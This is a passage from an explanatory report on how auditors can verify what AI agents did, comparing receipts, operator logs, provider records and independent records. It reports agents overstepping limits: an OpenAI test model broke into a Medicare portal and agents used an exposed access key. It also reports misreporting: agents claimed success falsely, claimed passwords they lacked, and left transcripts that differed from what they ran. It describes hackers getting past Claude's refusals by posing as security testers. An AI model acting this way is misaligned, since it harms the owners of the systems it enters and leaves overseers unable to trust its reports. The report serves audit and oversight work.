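It is also unclear whether "honest" is the right word for an agent that wrongly reports success. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in simulated physical spaces, offers two explanations for why an agent might report success after making no progress. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may use the report as a default way to end the task. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The study also found that one model, InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly continuing to move around instead.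 The absence of a success report is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened.

### When the signer produces the effect

The second premise fails in one important case. A bank debits an account by writing an entry in its ledger. The account's balance is whatever the ledger records, so writing the entry makes the debit rather than reporting it. If the bank signs that entry, the signed string is part of the effect. Philosophers of language call such statements performative. For example, a registrar marries a couple by pronouncing them married.

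This exception explains why auditors value a bank's records of its own accounts so highly, but it covers only the effects that the signer can bring about by writing. The bank's entry establishes that it debited the firm's account. If the bank also records that the payee received the money, that part is only a report, because another bank keeps the payee's account. The same is true if it records that the payee delivered the goods.

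The signed text also has to be the ledger entry, or come with proof that it matches the ledger. A bank statement describes the ledger, and a dishonest or faulty system could produce a signed statement that differs from it. A genuine ledger entry can also be reversed later, so the auditor has to ask whether it was in effect at a particular time.

A law firm's agent rarely falls under the exception. Its harness can write "paid" as often as it likes without moving any money.

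### Authorization, reported outcome and observed effect

Toraman applies this reasoning to receipts for agents' actions. In July 2026, reviewers of the first version of the draft pointed out that its phrase "real-world outcome" concealed three separate claims. The August revision keeps them apart:

1. **Authorization before the action.** A named, accountable party approved this exact action before it ran.
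2. **Reported outcome.** An identified receiving system reported a final status for the request, in its own terms.
3. **Observed effect.** An identified witness observed the intended effect, judged against a criterion fixed before the action.

Each can fail while the other two hold. The email to the press in the March case reached its recipient without a valid grant. A properly authorised payment can fail at the bank. A warehouse system can report that it moved a box when its gripper missed the box, which is why Toraman does not accept motor readings alone as an observation of the box.

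The criterion for "effect" has to come first, just as an auditor settles the decision rule before reading the logs. Otherwise a firm whose payment failed could decide afterwards that "effect" meant only that the bank received the instruction.

A receipt in Toraman's format establishes none of the three. It can contain an approver's name, but only as a label that the issuer entered. The receipt is limited in this way because the issuer writes it at what Toraman calls the governed boundary, the point at which the operator's controls allow, refuse, postpone or send off an action. The issuer cannot observe what happens after that point.

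This is why the verdict EXECUTED means only that the agent's side dispatched the action or tried to, not that the receiving system accepted the request or that the request succeeded. If the receiving system answers "succeeded", that adds the claim that it accepted the request, but still leaves open whether the request succeeded. In Toraman's words, "a report is not an effect". "Dispatched" would have been a clearer name for the verdict, since most people who read "payment executed" will assume that the payee has the money.

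One participant in the discussion proposed adding a field for physical completion to every receipt, with "none" as the default. Toraman rejected the idea because the field would have changed the hash of every receipt that contained it, and because readers couldn't tell from a default whether an issuer had considered the question and claimed nothing or had never considered it. The draft leaves outcomes and observations to separate signed documents, each with its own signer and linked by hash to the action's receipt.

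### Valid, but insufficient

A receipt can pass every test a checker runs and still leave the question that was asked unanswered. Toraman treats validity and sufficiency as separate results. A receipt is valid if its signature, its format, its place in the chain and the identity behind the key are all correct, and sufficient if it settles the question.

The draft names four things that someone might want to know.

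| Question | Evidence that would be sufficient |
|---|---|
| Is this a genuine receipt for the action? | The valid receipt |
| What did the receiving system report? | An authenticated statement from that system about this action |
| Did the physical effect occur? | An authenticated observation by a witness whom the checker trusts for the purpose |
| Does anyone independent confirm the outcome? | Either of the previous two documents, signed by a different organisation |

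A receipt can settle only the first. It can never settle the last, because its issuer is the party whose account is in doubt. Two keys don't guarantee two independent parties, since one firm can hold both.

A checker who receives a valid receipt in reply to the third question should therefore report that proof of the effect is missing, not that the receipt is invalid. Calling it invalid would suggest tampering and hide the fact that the record is genuine but covers something else. If a receiving system reports success and a witness reports that nothing happened, Toraman wants both statements kept and the conflict reported as a finding.

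For now, the August draft mostly provides a vocabulary. It doesn't define a format for the outcome statement or the observation, and none of the software it describes can establish that two signers belong to different organisations. A vendor whose product follows the draft can offer genuine receipts, but a buyer who wants evidence of effects will have to get it elsewhere.

### A payment that comes back

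An invented example shows how different records cover different stages of a payment. On Monday at 11:00, the law firm's agent pays an expert witness's invoice for £4,000. The harness issues a receipt with the verdict EXECUTED. The bank's interface returns "accepted", and the bank debits the firm's account that afternoon. The expert has closed the account named on the invoice, so the expert's bank returns the money on Wednesday.

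All these records are genuine and nobody has made a false statement, but a reader who stopped at the receipt or the bank's answer would still believe that the firm had paid the expert.

| Question | Record that settles it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the firm's side issue a receipt for this payment? | The signed receipt | Yes |
| Did the instruction reach the bank? | The bank's log of incoming instructions | Yes |
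| What did the bank answer? | The bank's authenticated response | "Accepted" |
| Did the money leave the firm's account? | The firm's bank's ledger | Yes, on Monday |
| Did the expert's account receive it? | The expert's bank's ledger | No |
| Did the money come back? | The firm's bank's ledger | Yes, on Wednesday |
| Had someone approved this payee and amount? | The authorization server's grant log | Unknown from the payment records |

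The bank decides what "accepted" means, and it may mean only that the instruction was well formed and the account had enough money. The firm should find out what the bank means by it before basing a log entry on that response.

The result of a check also depends on when it is made. An auditor who checked the firm's bank account on Tuesday would have found the debit but not the later return. Hopley (2026), in *Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows*, proposes a signed statement for blockchain payments with three possible states: settled, pending finality and reversed. Each statement gives the state at one instant, under the risk model of the party making it. This is a better design than a single "paid" state, but a signature on "settled" will still verify after a reversal, so anyone relying on it has to look for a later statement.

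A payment on a public ledger can be checked against the ledger itself. *Settlement Evidence for Human-Approved Agent Payments* (Toraman, 2026) ties a payment authorization to a value that the payer commits to before sending. The checker then gets the ledger's record directly and looks for a transfer of the stated amount to the stated recipient with that value. Because the payer doesn't write this record, the checker doesn't have to rely on the payer's assurance. The record doesn't show whether the recipient did anything in return.

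Checking an internal ledger against an external statement is an old practice. *Cedulon* (2026), another draft on agents' payments, traces it to double-entry bookkeeping and claims only to make it work between programs. The firm's bookkeeper would have found the returned £4,000 at the next bank reconciliation. But an operator might skip that check because it has signed receipts, and so miss the returned payment.

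### What a click and a grant show

The last row of the table concerns authorization, where the same gap appears between a record and what it is supposed to show. Suppose the firm says its finance manager approved the payment. An auditor might find three things.

The first is a log entry for a click on "Confirm" in the agent's interface. As in the March case, the entry records only an interface event under the manager's account. She may have been away from her desk at the time.

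A receipt that names someone as the approver adds little evidence that they approved the action. Toraman points out that a receipt naming someone who has never held a key passes verification just as one naming the true approver does. The operator could refuse to issue a receipt unless the name matched the key that signed the approval, as the draft recommends, but the receipt doesn't show whether the operator did this. A verdict of "allowed" may also come from an automatic rule, with no person involved.

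A grant from the authorization server is much better evidence. Like the bank's debit, it is partly performative, because the server creates the permission by issuing the grant. A grant that lists the payee and the £4,000 establishes that permission existed for this payment, but one with only the wording "pay invoices" leaves open whether anyone approved this payee.

Zhao proves that this difference matters for any method of checking. The proof concerns sound rules, which never call a false claim supported or a true claim contradicted. The result, the authorization corollary, applies when a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect, such as the payee and the amount. If the independent records lack such an approval for even one action, no sound rule can find the claim supported.

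The proof compares two possible histories of the same payment:

- In the first, the manager saw the payee and the amount and approved them.
- In the second, she never did, and everything else happened in the same way.

The independent records don't contain the approval, so they can be identical whether or not the manager approved. The firm's own records can be identical too, because the firm writes them and could enter a confirmation that nobody gave. A rule applied to identical records must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the manager hadn't approved, so a sound rule can't return it from these records even when the manager did.

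This applies the argument about signatures to approval, and the proof doesn't depend on any weakness in the cryptography. It also covers a grant that omits a value. For example, if the grant doesn't name the payee, then in the second history the manager approved a payment to someone else and the agent made the expert the payee instead.

The corollary gives only a necessary condition. Zhao assumes that an approval recorded by an independent server for a signed-in account came from the account's holder. That assumption would be false if a thief used the manager's password, or an assistant used her computer, to give the approval. Independent evidence of the login would then matter as much as the grant.

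Even when the right person grants approval, the grant doesn't show what she understood. She may have read the invoice carefully or approved her fortieth request of the morning without looking. Zhao notes that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output. A log of confirmations doesn't show that they can do either. Asking for a click on every action may make the problem worse, so Zhao prefers one approval for a clearly defined batch.

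An operator who wants evidence that approvers pay attention could plant requests that ought to be refused, such as an invoice with the wrong payee, and count how many they catch. That would measure how carefully approvers usually read, but it wouldn't show what the manager was thinking when she approved the £4,000.

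## Can a missing or false entry be found from the agent's own record?

An auditor who has only the agent's own record can sometimes catch a false entry, because it may contradict other entries. A missing entry is harder to catch, and Zhao proves from a few assumptions that nothing in the record can establish that the record is complete. Experiments from 2026 measure how often people and language models notice false or missing entries.

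### Two histories and one log

The proof makes assumptions about what each party can do. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out actions, but it never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records.

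Suppose the claim is that every external email the agent sent in one week had a valid grant. Two histories fit the model:

| | Emails the agent sent | Agent's log | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| History 1 | a and b, both with grants | a, b | True |
| History 2 | a and b with grants, c without one | a, b | False |

In History 2 the agent's side left c out of the log. An auditor who receives the log can't tell which history took place.

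Zhao's Lemma 1 generalizes this result. If two possible histories leave a checking rule the same records, but the claim is true in the first history and false in the second, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The proof about the finance manager's approval used this lemma. A more skilled auditor would face the same limit, because the records don't show how the histories differ.

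The coverage corollary follows from Lemma 1. Suppose that in every possible history, the agent could have sent one more email in breach of the policy without changing any independent record. If we add such an email to any history in which the claim is true, and the agent's side leaves it out of the log, the records stay the same but the claim becomes false. The rule therefore can't return "supported". An auditor who reads only the operator's logs is always in this position, since there is no independent record that the extra email could change.

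It also follows that evidence that a log is intact doesn't show that it is complete. In History 1, the harness chains and signs its entries for a and b and sends the checkpoint (2, h2) to an outsider. It does the same in History 2, because it never wrote an entry for c. The signatures verify and the checkpoint matches in both histories, so they can't justify "supported" either. The fifth email that nobody logged is an example of this.

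*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies similar reasoning to legal questions. A bare action log may show that an agent carried out a step, but not whether a person had the authority and time to stop it.

An operator's own log can still be evidence against the operator. If a policy forbids emails to the press and the log records one, the auditor can find that the log contradicts the operator's claim, because the model assumes that the agent's side never invents actions. Under the same assumptions, the log can't show that the operator complied.

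The assumption about invented actions is open to doubt, because the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) found transcripts showing different commands from the ones the agents had run. Dropping the assumption doesn't help the operator. It only adds possible histories, so the results above still hold, and the auditor can no longer assume that an incriminating entry is true.

Like the authorization corollary, these results give only necessary conditions. If the gateway logs c, the auditor learns that the agent sent it, but she still needs a complete grant log to find out whether c had a grant. To support the claim, she also needs evidence that no email can bypass the gateway.

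### Numbered entries and withheld entries

If the harness numbers the entries, the numbering won't show that c is missing, because a is entry 1, b is entry 2, and c never gets a number. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for systems of several agents in which components outside the agents assign a number to each item that passes through a channel, such as a tool call or a message between agents. A missing entry then leaves a gap, but only on channels that one of these components watches.

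An entry can also exist and never reach the auditor. *Notarized Agents* (2026) considers an owner who asks a log's operator for every receipt linked to one token. Each receipt in the reply may verify, but the owner can't tell whether the operator held some back. The owner can avoid this problem by downloading the whole log and searching it, though this takes more resources. Sending each receipt to several independent logs also helps, because every operator would have to withhold the receipt to hide it.

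### What agent frameworks keep by default

An operator could avoid these problems by keeping a second record that its agent doesn't write, but agent software rarely comes with one. *HEARSAY* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them built for writing software, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. Only three frameworks kept a log to which the program only added entries, and one of these included a checksum that the program computed over its own log.

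The session records, the files in which a framework stores its runs, looked worse on a finer scale. Fourteen of the sixteen frameworks either kept no durable session record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation, so an auditor of those frameworks can't assume that the entries are the ones the harness first wrote.

The audit relied on language models to read the code. One model judged each framework three times and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave partial credit on the last. Two people re-judged a sample of verdicts on other properties, and their agreement, 26 of 33, was just below the researchers' 80% threshold. They did not check the verdicts on whether outsiders could check the records, so a human reading of the sixteen codebases would still be useful. The audit also left out products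 without public source code, such as Claude Code, and four of the frameworks it covered were nearly dormant.

According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents write a simple log file that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that the mainstream platforms for tracing agents, such as LangSmith and Langfuse, rely on the operator to cooperate. That is sensible for a debugging product, whose user is the operator, but it becomes a problem when the operator gives the same trace to a customer as proof.

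### One falsified log and one leaky one

Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when a harness falsifies its own log. They took aider, an open-source coding harness, added a hash chain over its record, and altered the function that saves the model's replies. In 14 runs, the function left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never made, that every test had passed after the change.

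The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. The test demonstrates a known limit, but it is useful for answering a vendor who offers a verified chain as proof that a log is accurate.

More worryingly, a record can be incomplete even when nobody has altered the software. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sends three at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection, so the saved record looks like a complete and orderly run.

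In 19 of 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5, the agent's record lacked tool calls. Of the 412 calls that the model sent, 37 were missing: 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and two were unexplained. The researchers noticed only because they kept a second record outside the harness.

SWE-agent rejected these calls, so the gaps concern what the agent tried to do, not what it did. They are less serious than an unlogged email, but they can hide an earlier attempt, as in the example of the agent that rewrote a blocked email.

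How often SWE-agent's records were misleading depended on the model. A stricter count found misleading records in 15 runs with GPT-5.5 (down from 19), 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 4 of 28 with Claude Sonnet 5. An operator could therefore make its logs less complete by switching models, without changing the logging code. Across five harnesses, the stricter count found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. Nothing in a record showed whether it was misleading.

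Nian and colleagues regard missing logs as normal in systems that several parties run. They describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the right keys can later work out which agent wrote each surviving passage, even after the names and logs have gone. The method can't show whether an action followed a policy.

### Can a careful reader spot the alteration?

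Lemma 1 rules out certainty, but an auditor might accept a reader who usually notices when something is wrong. Dai and colleagues tested whether readers do, using records from 140 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted fourteen programming tasks twice in each of five harnesses, with a limit of seven minutes per run. Eight tasks recreated faults from real production incidents in small invented codebases, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in open-source projects.

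Three language models then read the records one at a time. Each record came with the output of the failing test before the run and the code changes at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was working on, say whether it fixed the fault, and say whether anyone had altered the record.

For the last question, the researchers made altered copies of 115 records. Each copy had one change: a missing entry, a rewritten one (such as a failed test changed to a pass) or an invented one. Three people from a panel of twenty also judged each original and each copy, and the majority decided. A separate group of five people named faults in one record per task.

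| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered copies | Flagged clean originals | Omissions flagged | Inventions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| People | 11 of 14 | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. Sonnet 5 had the fewest false alarms but missed half of the alterations. DeepSeek flagged records with missing entries about as often as clean records, so its verdict was almost useless for detecting omissions. The people raised more false alarms than Sonnet 5 and missed more alterations.

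If an operator altered one record in ten and an auditor screened them all with Sonnet 5, about half of the records it flagged would be clean, according to a rough calculation from the model's rates. A record it passed would still have about a 6% chance of having been altered, compared with 10% before screening.

These rates apply to careful alterations. In the first attempt, a model shown the original and the altered copy side by side identified the altered one 84% of the time, because the script had left traces such as wrong timestamps and token counts. After five rounds of repairs, the model was right 57.5% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing, and the researchers used those versions. A less careful forger would probably be caught more often, but an operator that controls its own harness can take as much care as it likes.

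The researchers also gave Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek the falsified aider records and asked outright whether each was a faithful account of the run:

| Record | Sonnet 5 called it unfaithful | DeepSeek called it unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
| Model's reply left out | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| False statement about tests added | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 |

Neither model could tell a record with a missing reply from an honest one. Sonnet 5 caught every false statement, because the record included a claim that a test had been run but no test output. A forger who also invented the output would have removed that clue. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers asked Sonnet 5 only what had happened in the run, it quoted the false statement as the agent's own report in all 14 cases, passing it on to the reader.

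The study is a preprint, and its short programming tasks are very different from a month of a law firm's email. In a longer log, a forger has more places to hide a change, but a reader also has more entries to compare. Nobody has yet measured which effect is larger.

### Good for diagnosis, poor for audit

The models' success at naming faults shows that these records are worth keeping. The three models named the fault in 17%, 14% and 3% of runs when given only the final code, and in 91%, 74% and 81% when given the record and the two outside items. The true rates with the record may be lower, because the model graders passed 18 of a sample of 25 answers, while three people who re-marked the sample accepted only 12. The advantage over the code alone remained.

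Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument for logs in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. A benchmark that reports only pass or fail can hide an agent's shortcuts or dangerous actions, which the log may reveal.

A developer looking for a fault assumes the agent's record is accurate and uses it to find where the run went wrong. She can test her answer by changing the code and running it again, so a misleading record wastes some of her time. An auditor first has to determine whether the record is accurate. If she gets that wrong, no later test will reveal the mistake unless she has a record from another source.

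The log may also lack the information needed for a particular purpose. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a booking log that records the call to the airline's system but not whether the traveller saw the final fare before the purchase. That is enough for a developer to reproduce an error, but it doesn't settle a dispute about consent. Keeping everything isn't a good remedy, because a log that holds private messages and passwords creates new risks.

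A reader might still use such a record safely if they could tell strong evidence from weak. Dai and colleagues tested this by requiring the three models to quote a passage for every answer and state whether anything beyond the agent's own words supported the answer. They then used a mechanical rule to check who had written each passage. The rule was lenient because it counted a tool's output as corroboration even though the harness itself had recorded that output.

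| Reader | Corroborated, by its own account | Corroborated, by the rule | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87% | 69% | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 48% | 46 |

Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, and all of those came from the two items the researchers had supplied. Between 4% (Sonnet 5) and 15% (DeepSeek) of the quotations didn't appear in the material. Five people who checked 100 of the rule's decisions agreed with 82, and most of their disagreements about authorship would have lowered the corroborated share.

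Anyone who uses a language model to review agent logs should expect the same error. The review may state that the logs confirm a finding when it is quoting the agent's own closing message. A buyer can guard against this by requiring that every passage cited in the review be labeled with its writer, and that a program, not the model, add the label.

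## What can the model provider's records add?

An agent needs a reply from its model before each new step, so the company that serves the model receives every request from the harness and produces every reply. If the company stores them, an auditor has a record of part of the run from a source other than the harness.

Take entry 2 in the law firm's log, the summary emailed to outside counsel. The provider might hold these records of it:

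| Record | What it would contain |
|---|---|
| Request | The lawyer's instruction, the harness's standing instructions, text from the case folder and the results of earlier tool calls |
| Reply | The model's call to the email tool, with the recipient and the message |
| Account and key | The customer's account and the key the harness used, but not the person at the keyboard |
| Time | When the request arrived, by the provider's clock |
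| Model version | Which version of the model replied |
| Safety flags | Whether an automatic filter marked the request or the reply |
| Hosted tools | Nothing for this email, because the firm's harness runs the email tool; a web search that the provider ran itself could appear |

The provider doesn't see what the harness does with the reply. The harness might send the email, hold it for approval, change the recipient or drop it. The provider learns the result only if the harness includes it in the next request, and even then it sees only the harness's version. Dai and colleagues point out that the output of a run's last tool call never goes back to the model. If sending the email was the agent's last step, the provider has no record of the mail service's response.

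Provider records could still help with the fifth email, which a script sent without passing through the harness. If the model wrote that script, the provider may have the reply that contains it.

A dishonest operator can also put false statements into these records. The firm could write in a request that the finance manager had approved a payment, and the provider would store that statement. But the firm could not backdate it, because it controls neither the provider's clock nor its storage.

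### Comparing 708 calls

Dai and colleagues checked whether a provider's copies of model calls are accurate enough to use. In 84 runs with GPT-5.5, all traffic between the harness and the model passed through a logging program outside the harness. The harness had no other route to the network. They then retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and every request and reply matched the outside log byte for byte.

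In all 84 runs, comparing the harness's records with the provider's copies gave the same findings as comparing them with the outside log. The provider's copies would therefore have revealed the tool calls that SWE-agent left out of its records. They also add protection that the outside log alone can't, because an operator could rewrite its own log but not the provider's copies.

The researchers later added two harnesses, and the provider's records turned out to have gaps:

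| Harnesses | Model calls | Copies the provider returned | Copies that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| aider, mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent | 708 | 708 | 708 |
| cline | 268 | 192 | 192 |
| opencode | 316 | 234 | 234 |

More than a quarter of the calls from Cline and opencode had no stored copy, so an auditor can't treat a missing provider record as proof that an agent never made a call. These two harnesses stream their requests, so the reply arrives in pieces, and the other three don't. That may explain the missing copies, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

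The researchers retrieved each copy by its identifier. If an auditor gets the identifiers from the operator, the operator can withhold some of them, just as it can withhold receipts. The auditor should therefore ask the provider for every call under the account, though that list would still omit calls made through another account or another company's model. The study also tested only one provider, and the researchers were the operator. A provider might be less forthcoming in a dispute between a customer and a third party.

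### How long the records last

The researchers collected their copies within 24 hours. Auditors usually arrive much later, when the provider may have deleted the text.

In 2025, OpenAI kept its abuse-detection logs, which could include requests and replies, for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. Anthropic's terms for business customers also provided for deletion within 30 days, except for text that its systems had flagged as breaking its usage policy. Anthropic could keep that text for up to two years and the scores from its safety filters for up to seven. Under a 30-day limit, an auditor who began work in May on the law firm's March emails would find the text of unflagged calls deleted.

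Both companies also offered some customers zero data retention, under which the provider generally doesn't store the text once it has replied. Anthropic still kept the results of its safety filters for these customers, so it might know that a filter had flagged a request without being able to show what the request said. Providers revise these terms and individual contracts can differ, so an auditor needs the version that applied to this customer in the period of the claim.

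A court can stop a provider from deleting records. In May 2025, the US judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because it had nothing of theirs to preserve.

The customer's own traces of its calls may disappear even sooner. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of LevelBlue, a security company that sells investigations of such incidents, says that firewall records of connections to AI platforms are often gone when investigators arrive. She says some clients promised logs, then reported three days later that they couldn't find them or had never stored them. She was describing employees' unapproved use of AI, but an agent's connections would appear in the same firewall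 records. An operator that expects to need the provider's copies should have them sent to an outside auditor on a schedule, well before the deletion date.

### When the harness misleads the model

A provider's records can contain an exact copy of false information. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with 14 runs of the harness mini-SWE-agent, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to repair faulty code. They inserted a small program that intercepted the results of the agent's commands. Whenever the task's main test failed, the program replaced the output with a report that the test had passed, so both the model and the harness's record received the false report.

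Eleven of the 14 runs produced a failing result, which the program replaced with a false one. In those runs, the harness's record and the log of model traffic agreed, but both were wrong. A provider's copy would have contained the same false result, because the provider receives what the harness sends.

The researchers caught the falsehood using exit codes, the numbers that programs return to the operating system when they finish. Zero normally means success. A monitor outside the harness had logged every process's exit code. Comparing these codes with the results in the harness's record flagged all 11 runs and none of 14 honest ones.

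In 12 of the 14 runs the model repaired the fault anyway. In the other two the fault remained, and Sonnet 5 correctly reported this when it judged the runs from the harness's record. When the researchers added the outside log, Sonnet 5 changed both answers and wrongly reported a successful repair. Two runs can't establish a rate, but they are a reason not to treat the provider's copy as confirmation of a tool result. The harness supplied the result to both records, so there is still only one source.

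An exit code shows that a test failed, but not what the test printed. An operator that controlled the whole machine could also tamper with the monitor as well as the harness.

### What Anthropic could see of GTG-1002

As in Zhao's March case, whether a provider's records are independent depends on who is under suspicion. A provider has little stake in whether the law firm's manager approved a payment, so its records are independent evidence about the firm's agent. But it has a large stake in claims about its own models, its own agents and how well it detects misuse.

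Both situations arose in a hacking campaign that Anthropic described in its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. According to the report, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic had high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state, and estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

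Although Anthropic was outside the hackers' operation, it had good evidence of what they asked Claude to do. It could see their accounts, the pace of their requests, Claude's tool calls and the results that came back to the model. It could also see that they got round Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

Anthropic's records aren't enough to support some of the report's conclusions. Calculating Claude's share of the work requires knowing how much the hackers did themselves, and much of that could have happened where Anthropic couldn't see it. An account record also isn't enough to tie the hackers to a government. The transcripts were an unreliable guide to which break-ins had succeeded, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. To its credit, Anthropic reported this problem itself.

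Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file hashes that defenders can look for in their own systems. Without them, outsiders had nothing to compare with Anthropic's account. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Readers had no records that would have let them discover this large error themselves.

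Anthropic's report partly answers the objection. The company said it had notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities, and those organisations could compare its account with their own logs. It may also have had good reasons to withhold details that would identify victims. But readers still had to trust Anthropic, which sells both the model and its safeguards, for the estimate of 80 to 90% that attracted much of the attention.

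### The Medicare portal

In the second case the model provider, OpenAI, was also the operator. In June 2026, it was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of its public products. It gave the model a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia.

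Two reports by the Australian magazine Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, give most of the dates. The first draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The model enters the portal | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show |
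| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access during a review of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | Nobody at Services Australia that day |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | Testers confirm the weakness; the agency takes the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency |
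| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs advisers | The office of the responsible minister |
| 19 September | The minister's team passes on the news | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | The public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | |
| 6 October | OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary committee | |
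| 23 November | The government releases the emails and messages | |

OpenAI's records were essential here. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. But OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the access in its own records and another four to tell the agency. It looked only because its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. By contrast, Infosecurity Magazine reports that monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute picked up unusual traffic from an agent under evaluation, and staff contained the incident within an hour.

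Kwon said the later delay occurred because OpenAI wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, which he now considers a mistake. The size of the archive probably explains some of the earlier delay. OpenAI is searching around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, which costs more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

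OpenAI also gave two different accounts of what the model had taken. Its email of 10 September reported "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On 28 September it published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which acknowledged that the model had retrieved credentials, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) and Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

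OpenAI may have found more in its records between the two dates, or it may have used "credentials" in two senses. In the meantime, a briefing for the Australian minister on 18 September stated there was no evidence of access to credentials. An official reading that briefing couldn't tell whether the statement was based on the agency's own logs or repeated OpenAI's email. The agency's security team was still searching its logs that day for anything the model had done that the email left out.

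The claim that the model did not reach patients' records has better support. Anews reports that, according to Australian officials, the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims. This evidence is about the agency's computers, so it doesn't depend on how well OpenAI searched its transcripts.

OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. According to IT-Online's account of the statement, OpenAI acknowledged that it was unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depended on the department's access policies. A complete transcript could show every query the agents made, but only the system's owner can say which ones it permitted.

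Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no similar cases in Australia. It had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This is useful but weaker evidence than OpenAI's admission, which was against the company's interest and can be checked by the victim. Anthropic is asking others to trust both its archive and its search. It could strengthen its claim by planting known violations among the transcripts and publishing how many the search found.

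OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, and Kwon said this had allowed it to report another incident to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours. The Australian government has since decided to make prompt reporting compulsory. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that the government accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator that can impose penalties, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027. For now, AI companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

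### Back to the March emails

Provider records could have changed one finding in the law firm's March audit. The auditor could not decide whether the fourth email was a violation, because someone else with access to the agent's mail account might have sent it. The provider might still have a model reply, produced under the firm's account a few seconds before the email was delivered, that contains a request to send a file to the same recipient. With that reply, the auditor could be fairly confident that the agent sent the email. She would then have good grounds to report a violation, because the authorization server holds no grant for that email.

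If the provider returned no such reply, she would have learned little, since the copy might be missing or the agent might have used a different account. Provider records would not help with the email whose grant the firm may have lost in the storage migration, because any approval would have passed between a person and the authorization server without going through the model.

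## What can a record kept outside the agent's system establish?

A model provider can show that the model generated a request to send an email to outside counsel, but not that the email was delivered. To check what happened next, an auditor needs a record from somewhere the email had to pass through or reach, such as the operating system of the machine that runs the harness, the network, the law firm's mail gateway, or outside counsel's own mail server.

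### Five places to keep a record

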